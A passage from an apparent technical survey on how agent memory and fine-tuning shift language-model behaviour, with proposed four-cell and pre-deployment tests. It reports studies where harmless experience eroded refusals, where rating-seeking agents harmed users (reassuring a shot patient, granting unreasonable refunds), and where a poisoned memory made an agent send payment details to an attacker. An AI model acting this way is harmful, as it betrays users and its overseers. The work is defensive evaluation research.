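Whether memory helps also depends on how capable the model is. *REM* (2026) gave five models the same memory of earlier coding work. The three weaker models, which solved at most 31.3% of the tasks unaided, gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points from a written guide to that work. The two strongest lost 2.0 to 9.1 points under every memory condition. They lost points even when the researchers supplied an ideal document, so poor retrieval can't explain the loss. Each model had only one run, so the pattern is more reliable than the individual figures. The pattern suggests that if fine-tuning makes a model more capable, memory that used to help it could start to lower its score.

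The effect of stored memory also depends on the type of task. In *Memory Tax* (2026), methods that condense past work into strategies could beat retrieving similar past examples on web tasks, but several of them did worse than simple retrieval on tool-use tasks.

Testing only recall can miss the effect of out-of-date experience, because an agent can remember the experience correctly and still benefit less from it. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents with out-of-date experience still got details such as the participants right in 95% to 100% of runs, but lost much of the benefit that valid experience gave.

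### Habits inherited from a previous model

A new model that continues from an agent's stored history may also adopt the previous model's habits. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tasks that span several sessions. In one task, the agent buys six compatible products, one per session, within a shared budget. One model handles the first sessions, and another finishes the task with the full history in its prompt, including the first model's reasoning. For comparison, the second model also does the whole task itself.

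To measure how much of a habit the new model takes over, Choi and colleagues calculate

share taken over = (v_inherited − v_own) / (v_previous − v_own)

Here v_own is the new model's average with its own history, v_previous is the previous model's average with its own history, and v_inherited is the new model's average with the previous model's history. Suppose the new model's search queries average 4 words with its own history and 8.5 with the inherited one, while the previous model's queries average 10 words. The share is (8.5 − 4) / (10 − 4), or 75%.

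With its own history, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the 4-billion-parameter version. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model had. The smaller model did both more often after inheriting the larger model's history.

Models generally performed better when they inherited a stronger model's history and worse when they inherited a weaker model's. This may be because a weaker model leaves more failures behind, such as a wrong purchase that later products must match. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs in which the new model's own history and the inherited one had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The effects were smaller but mostly went in the same direction, so the predecessor's success rate doesn't fully explain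 them. The control is imperfect because two histories with the same results can still contain different mistakes and information.

The researchers also tried removing the reasoning from the inherited history, or replacing each session with a summary. The table shows the average percentage of remaining tasks that the new model completed.

| Previous model → new model | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
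|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B → Qwen 27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 4B → DeepSeek | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 27B → Qwen 4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek → Qwen 4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Both kinds of editing reduced the transfer of habits. Summaries helped the stronger models but nearly halved the weaker model's score, perhaps because they removed good examples, useful information or both. The study reports only one run per setting. The change in habits also doesn't by itself prove that it caused the change in performance.

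Choi and colleagues swapped one model for a different one and did not test swapping a model for its fine-tuned version. If the same effect occurs after fine-tuning, an adapted model that is given the original model's history will partly behave like the original. A test using that history would then understate the change in behaviour caused by fine-tuning, and more of the change would appear as new records replaced the old ones.

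### Harmless experience can weaken refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. They then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25% of requests, so measuring only refusals would overstate the increase in harm.

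Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they earned. None of the seven models they tested acted unsafely without the history. In more than 60% of cases with the history, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned high ratings but harmed the user or the business. One medical agent, whose history showed high ratings for reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The researchers designed the histories to elicit unsafe choices, so these rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

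Stored memory can change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its behaviour was much less safe. Testing the agent only at launch would have missed this change. Telling the coding agent to treat memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

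*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with fixed weights. Agents first gathered experience from harmless web or household tasks, then received harmful requests. Compliance with those requests rose for every model on all three safety tests. The increase was 6 to 14 points on BrowserART, a test for web agents, and 2 to 12 points on the other two.

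The increase might have come from the prompt's added length rather than its content, so the researchers replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the agents' compliance with the harmful requests in BrowserART, this time after they had collected experience as they worked.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
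| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length therefore explains little of the increase. When Zhao and colleagues read cases that had changed from safe to unsafe, they found that most of the retrieved experience included examples of how to carry out a task but none of when to stop. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience had mainly helped the agent produce output in a valid format. In these cases, the agent had seemed safe earlier partly because it couldn't complete the task.

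Storing examples of refusals reduced harmful compliance, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

### Tool drift

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a user's private preferences affect the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool for unrelated professional work. In one example, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent chooses a "quick" check before merging a large product catalogue when it should choose a "comprehensive" one. The study uses neutral memories as the control. Extra instructions would control for the length of the prompt, but not for the presence of personal memories.

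The test has 105 scenarios. In each, the agent makes the same tool call with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that express a preference such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories match the biased ones in length, format and detail. A fixed rule counts how many important settings change from their no-memory value to a worse one. If b is the share that worsens with biased memories and n the share with neutral memories, then

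tool drift = b − n

For GPT-5.4, b was 0.50 and n was 0.07, so tool drift (b − n) was 0.43. Across eight models, n ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 and b from 0.38 to 0.83. Without subtracting n, the measure would attribute to the preferences changes that any personal memories might cause.

These figures are deliberately worst-case, because a language model repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to maximise drift in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario biased memories written for a different one, drift fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. Drift therefore persists when the wording doesn't match, but it is much smaller for some models. Nobody has measured how often it occurs in ordinary use.

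The effect also appears in a model's activations. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, biased memories shifted the activations in the same direction as explicit instructions to be impatient or thrifty. Steering against that direction restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases, which is evidence that the shift helps cause the drift.

### A four-cell test for an adapted agent

Fine-tuning an agent's model and then letting the agent collect new experience changes both the model and the stored memory. Testing the original and fine-tuned models with both the old and new memory stores can separate the two effects. No published study appears to have done this with a model and its own fine-tuned version, so the design below is a proposal.

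Several studies come close. Choi and colleagues, Goyal and Ray, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) each gave two different models one another's memories. Goyal and Ray measured accuracy after changing which model wrote the memories. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned agents to make better use of retrieved experience. In *ENGRAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on an agent's experience and compared the new model without that memory to the original model with it. This suits their aim of deciding when the agent can stop retrieving the records, but it changes the model and the memory together. They also compared the two models with memory, but did not test each model with both old and new memory.

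Suppose a company fine-tunes its assistant on tenancy law. The old memory store contains records of the original model's work, and the new one contains three months of records from the fine-tuned model. The company measures how often the assistant asks for the tenant's approval before it sends a letter to the landlord. The results in this example are hypothetical.

| | Old memory | New memory |
|---|---|---|
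| Original model | 92% | 88% |
| Adapted model | 86% | 64% |

Starting from the original model with the old memory, the effects are

model's effect = 86 − 92 = −6 points

memory's effect = 88 − 92 = −4 points

interaction = 64 − 86 − 88 + 92 = −18 points

They add up to the total fall of 28 points. If the two changes had acted independently, the adapted model with the new memory would have asked for approval 82% of the time. The extra 18-point fall occurs only when the changes are combined. For example, the new memory may contain cases in which a quick letter pleased the tenant, and the adapted model may be more inclined to follow them.

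If the company had tested the adapted model only with the old memory, it would have found a 6-point fall and might have deployed the assistant. With the new memory, the difference between the models is 24 points. Retraining the model or filtering the new memory might fix the problem, and the company could test each remedy by rerunning the tests in the adapted model's row.

The interaction is harder to measure than the other effects because it combines the noise from four results. With 400 separate requests in each cell, the smallest detectable shift is about 10 points for the interaction and about 6 for the model's effect. Using the same requests in all four cells and comparing the results request by request would normally reduce both figures.

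Percentages can also create or hide an interaction near the top of the scale, so repeating the calculation with odds is a useful check. If each change had independently multiplied the odds of asking for approval, the last cell would be about 80%. The invented result of 64% is still well below that.

The company should stop the agent from writing to either store during the test, so that early questions can't affect later answers. It should also build each store more than once, since chance affects what an agent saves. The two stores in the example differ in both author and subject. To separate their effects, the company could have both models save their experience from the same tasks, so that only the author differs.

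Testing both models without memory would also show whether the old store had been maintaining a behaviour. Adding a matched control would show whether the legal content of the fine-tuning data caused the model's effect. Replacing the new store with unrelated memories would show whether its content matters. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) used this last control for research agents and found that relevant notes had little advantage over unrelated ones for three models and did worse for a fourth.

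### Removing memories one at a time

If the new store causes a problem, the developer still has to find the records responsible. *Live-Evo* (2026) reruns each task without the guidance the agent drew from its memories. This measures the combined effect of the retrieved memories, but not the effect of each one.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) test memories one at a time in *DriftGuard*. They save the agent's state just before an action, then run it twice from there, once with all the retrieved memories and once with the suspected harmful content removed from one of them. They do this three times for each memory and take the majority result. They record whether the next action changed, whether an attack or rule violation disappeared, and whether a task that had failed now succeeded.

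Reading an agent's stored memories is an unreliable way to find which ones change its behaviour. In Pan and colleagues' example of an agent booking a flight, the memory that looked most suspicious was harmless, while a routine-looking one led the agent to send the payment details to an attacker. But testing every memory is slow, because each needs its own reruns at every step.

As with the parts of a model, testing one memory at a time can miss the effects of combinations. If either of two stored cases is enough to make the assistant send letters without approval, removing just one won't change that behaviour. Pan and colleagues cite an attack that assembles memories that look harmless separately but cause harm together.

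The developer can guard against this by first removing all the retrieved memories. If the behaviour stops, but removing any single memory has no effect, the developer can then remove them in pairs. Four retrieved memories form only six pairs, but 20 form 190, so for larger sets, removing half at a time and narrowing the search is more practical.

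## What should be checked before an adapted model is deployed?

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a small open model to answer messages from patients who have just gone home. Before training, the developer and the clinical staff should write down what the assistant is for and what else people will probably ask it. Most patients will ask about their medicines, but some will ask about a child's fever or a benefits form, and eventually someone will ask for a forged prescription.

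They should also fix a tolerance for each measure, meaning the largest deterioration they would accept. If they wait until the results are in, they will be tempted to choose tolerances that the finished model happens to meet. An invented plan might begin like this:

| Use | Measure | Requirement, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: explaining discharge instructions | Replies a clinician rates correct and complete | Rise of at least 5 points |
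| Intended: messages that describe an emergency | Replies that tell the patient to seek urgent help | Fall of at most 1 point |
| Likely: requests for forged prescriptions or unrecorded drugs | Refusals | Fall of at most 5 points |
| Likely: harmless questions that sound alarming | Refusals | Rise of at most 3 points |
| Likely: emails, sums and other everyday tasks | Correct answers | Fall of at most 5 points |

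Multiplying a tolerance by the expected number of messages shows how many extra failures it would allow. If 2,000 messages a year describe an emergency, a 1-percentage-point fall means about 20 more patients who aren't told to seek help. The staff may decide that this is too many, but checking a stricter tolerance requires a larger test.

The first row requires an improvement because a model that is no better at its intended job isn't worth any side effects.

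### Running the comparison

The original model, a matched control and the adapted model then answer the same questions. The control could be the original model trained on the same number of ordinary conversations of similar length. All three should run with the system prompt, sampling settings and document access that the hospital will use. If the hospital might later turn off step-by-step reasoning to save money, the developer should test with reasoning on and off, since Kaplan found a large shift that appeared only with it off.

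Results for other models in the same domain can't replace this comparison. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged the refusal rates from seven sets of harmful requests. The average fell in 15 of the 16 fine-tuned models, but training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another.

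Fine-tuning on medical data lowered the average by 24 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 16 in a smaller one. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a dataset of general instructions, lowered it by 40 and 44 points respectively. The datasets may differ in size and form, so Dolly isn't a matched control, but the larger drops with Dolly give little reason to blame the medical content.

A single refusal test isn't enough either. After medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench set but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because SafeTune counts an AdvBench refusal only if the reply begins with a stock phrase but uses a judge model to score HarmBench.

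Some of the test prompts should cover harms specific to the new domain. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals on a general test fell by only 4 points. On prompts that invited unfair lending, it justified its decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion 95.8% of the time, up from 66.7%. Seth and colleagues also report that refusals of these prompts collapsed to 0%, but the original model had refused only 8.3%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none, which could easily be chance, while biased justifications rose from 16 to 23, which is more convincing evidence of a change.

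The hospital should next search the answers for changes that nobody listed, using the discovery methods described earlier, and confirm any important ones on new questions. It needs to examine the model's internals only if a shift remains unexplained or a repair depends on the cause. If the assistant keeps a memory store, the four-cell test can separate the effects of the new model from those of the new memories.

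### Pass, fail or not enough data

For each change, the model passes if the whole 90% interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies beyond it. If the interval crosses the tolerance, there isn't enough data to decide.

In SafeTune's clinical case, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its score on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 52.5% to 50.6%. Refusals fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench and from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench, and the model began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. They then tried several repairs that edit the weights without further training. The best, SafeMerge, blends the adapted weights layer by layer with those of a safer version of the model.

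The table compares the adapted model with the original, before and after this repair, using a tolerance of 5 points. The intervals are estimates that assume 200 prompts for each refusal test (which fits the published percentages) and about 4,000 exam questions. They also treat the models' results as separate samples.

| Test | Adapted model | Verdict | After SafeMerge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
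| HarmBench refusals | −29.5 (−36 to −23) | Fail | −15.0 (−22 to −8) | Fail |
| AdvBench refusals | −14.5 (−20 to −9) | Fail | −4.0 (−8 to 0) | Not enough data |
| MedMCQA accuracy | −1.9 (−4 to 0) | Pass | +0.6 (−1 to +2) | Pass |

A developer who tested only medical knowledge would have passed the model. It is also unclear what the training achieved, since the model acquired what the researchers call a helpful medical persona but scored no higher on this test of medical knowledge than before. A hospital would need evidence that the training improved the answers its patients got.

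A model that fails a check shouldn't be deployed for the use that check covers. The matched control shows whether to look first for the cause in the training method or in the medical data. Another option is to withdraw that use, provided that something outside the model prevents people from using it that way.

If the result is "not enough data", the developer needs more questions or more answers per question, and should treat the measure as not passed until then. Sometimes collecting more data isn't practical. If the true fall on AdvBench is 4 points, showing that it is smaller than 5 would take roughly 3,000 prompts per model without pairing. Improving the repair may be easier than proving that the current one is barely good enough.

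A pass holds only for the tested version and settings. The developer should save the weights, system prompt, questions and results together, and repeat the comparison when any part of the assistant changes.

### Why a repair needs the full comparison again

A repair produces a new model, which can have new faults. One of the simplest methods, task arithmetic, calculates

θ_repaired = θ_adapted + α(θ_safer − θ_original)

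where θ_safer comes from giving the original model extra safety training, and α sets how much of that change to add. With α = 0.2, the clinical model's HarmBench refusals rose from 57.5% to 72.0% and its medical score stayed at about 50%. In a separate run at full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Adding more of a change that was meant to make the model safer had ruined it.

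Another repair, RESTA, did milder damage that is easier to miss. It raised HarmBench refusals by 2.5 points but lowered AdvBench refusals by 5 points and the medical score by about 4. In a different experiment, a repair called SCRUB reduced a model's score on school arithmetic to zero.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Their method writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights. When they tested an early version on a medical Llama 2 model, the success rate of one automated attack dropped from 31% to 4%. The success rate of a second attack, which manipulates how the model samples words, dropped from 18.4% to 10.8% when prompts lacked the usual chat format, but rose from 1.4% to 2.8% when they had it.

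The finished method, SPECTRA, limits the edit to the part of each weight matrix that is most active on harmful requests. If h is the matrix's normal output and r the refusal direction, the new output is

h′ = h + βr, with β = α r·(Πh)

where Π keeps only the part of h that harmful requests typically produce. A harmless question should leave little after this step, so β should be close to zero and the answer should barely change. Chhabra and colleagues tested this by measuring false refusals and domain knowledge as well as attacks, and they report that false refusals hardly changed.

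A very high refusal rate can also signal a problem. One repair in SafeTune's wider comparison raised a code model's average refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, but the original model's rate had been 78.1%. Testing the repaired model on harmless requests would show whether it had become safer or was refusing too much.

All these tests still use the original model as the reference. SafeMerge raised the damaged clinical model's HarmBench score by 14.5 points, but the model's refusal rate was still 15 points lower than before fine-tuning.

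In the credit-risk assistant, SafeTune's diagnosis pointed mainly to the later layers, but strong steering there made the model much worse at its task. Gentler steering in the early layers reduced the share of replies with biased reasons from 91.7% to 83.3% without lowering the quality of the model's decisions. The original model's share was 66.7%, so this repair would also fail a 5-point tolerance if there were enough prompts to give a verdict.

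### Choosing training data that does less damage

Preventing a shift would be better than repairing it. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, choose training examples that improve the new task while changing other behaviour as little as possible. The developer supplies a small set of examples of the target task and a reference set of prompts on which the model's answers should stay the same. The method first works out the best small change to the weights, Δθ:

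maximise −g·Δθ, subject to ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ and a limit on the size of Δθ

Here g is the slope of the target task's loss, so the first expression is the expected improvement. F measures how much the original model's answers to the reference prompts would change if the weights moved in a given direction. Its definition applies the idea behind elastic weight consolidation to combinations of weights instead of single ones. The limit on unwanted change is ρ. Software then picks the training examples whose combined effect comes closest to the ideal Δθ.

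In the medical experiment, Jung and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 500 exam questions chosen from a pool of 2,000. Choosing them with SAFE-DRIFT raised accuracy on MedQA, another medical exam, by 1.5 points, while four other selection methods raised it by 2.1 to 3.9. The score on TruthfulQA, part of the reference set, fell by 3.8 points with SAFE-DRIFT and by 6.2 to 8.3 with the other methods.

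This may partly reflect the model learning less. SAFE-DRIFT lost about 2.5 points on TruthfulQA for each point gained on MedQA, while random selection lost about 2.1. Training briefly on random questions might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers attribute the sharp trade-off to overlap between the tasks. They found that 77% of the medical questions would have improved MedQA scores partly through changes that also affected the reference answers.

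The results for programming are more encouraging. Training on the selected examples raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 13.2 percentage points, close to the best result of 13.6, and changed a measure of stereotyping the least. However, that change varied widely among the three training runs. In the data for emotional-support conversations, only 8% of the examples had this overlap, and arithmetic and general knowledge improved under every selection method.

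SAFE-DRIFT protects only the behaviours represented in the reference set, as the researchers acknowledge. A hospital whose reference set covered truthfulness but not emergencies would have no reason to expect fine-tuning to preserve the model's emergency advice. The uses listed at the start can therefore supply reference prompts, but the final test needs different questions about the same uses, along with some about behaviour the reference set doesn't cover.

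### What regulators and providers check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates assistants that count as medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can get later changes to an AI device approved in advance. A change control plan covers the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to market the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

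A hospital supplier that expects to fine-tune its model every year could put its test questions, tolerances and rules for repairs into the second part of its plan. The FDA examines the plan, but the manufacturer runs the tests, so the quality of the check depends on whether the plan covers the behaviours that change. Testing only medical accuracy would have missed the fall in refusals in SafeTune's clinical model.

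The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and the new training data. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. The Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties since 2 August 2026.

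Almost no domain fine-tune comes near that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. If each of the 8,000 consultations in SafeTune's clinical case had 500 tokens, one pass through them with a 3-billion-parameter model would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations, and a third of that is more than 400,000 times the computation in this example. Yet the fine-tuning in that case cut refusals on HarmBench by 29.5 points. The amount of computation is a simple test of who counts as a provider, but a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed.

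The provider of the original model must give companies that build on it information about its abilities and limits. This information helps the hospital choose a model, but it describes the model before the hospital fine-tuned it.

The finished product may be subject to its own legal requirements. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, medical devices remain under the Act's full rules for high-risk systems, and those rules apply to AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Draft guidance from May 2026 treats high-risk uses as intended if a company presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't exclude them. The list of uses at the start of the plan should therefore match the product's instructions and advertising.

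A company that fine-tunes its models for customers may also run a safety check before releasing the result. The customer should find out which harms the check covers, how many prompts it uses, and whether it applies a fixed threshold or compares the result with the original model. A model whose refusal rate fell from 87% to 57% would pass a fixed threshold of 50%, for example. A general check also isn't tailored to the omissions that are dangerous in a particular hospital, so the customer remains responsible for testing the emergency messages and the false refusals.

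### What the checks cost

Repairs of this kind take far longer to test properly than to make. SafeMerge took 4.3 seconds on the clinical model. SafeTune's full set has 4,015 harmful requests and 1,320 harmless ones that sound alarming. Running all of them once on the original, control and adapted models produces about 16,000 answers. At an average of 400 tokens each and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $6, and ten answers per prompt would cost about $64. Running the judge models and testing each repaired version would add to the cost.

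The control adds a second training run. This is affordable for small models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did all their fine-tuning on a single graphics processor, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. For a large commercial model, the second run could double the training bill.

People's time will often cost more than the computing. A clinician who spends three minutes on each of 300 replies needs 15 hours, and someone must also write realistic questions and check the judge model's labels. Giving every candidate a small test first, and only those that pass the long test, can save some of this effort because large failures show up quickly. For example, 200 prompts would have been enough to reveal the clinical model's fall on HarmBench.

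### Testing through an API

Many developers can access a model only through an API, an online service that accepts prompts and returns answers. They can still run all the behavioural tests, search the answers for unexpected differences and compare memory stores. If the service offers fine-tuning, they can also make a matched control by fine-tuning on a second dataset of the same size.

However, the service may change during the test. The developer should request a fixed version of each model where possible, send the prompts to all the models in mixed order over the same period, and include a null test. The original model must also remain available. If the company plans to withdraw it, the developer should first save several of its answers to each question, though these won't help with questions that someone thinks of later.

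Without the weights, the developer can't swap layers, measure activations, edit the model or use SAFE-DRIFT. Some services return the probabilities of a few likely tokens, which can help measure the probability of a rare answer that someone has already identified. Methods that need the scores of all tokens won't work.

There are also fewer options for repair. Seth and colleagues suggest steering or filters when a developer can't edit the weights, but steering requires access to the activations, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. The hospital could change the training data and fine-tune again, rewrite the system prompt, or add a filter that checks messages and replies. If it adds a filter, it should test the whole assistant with it in place, because a filter that blocks requests for forged prescriptions may also block a patient who asks how to renew a real one.
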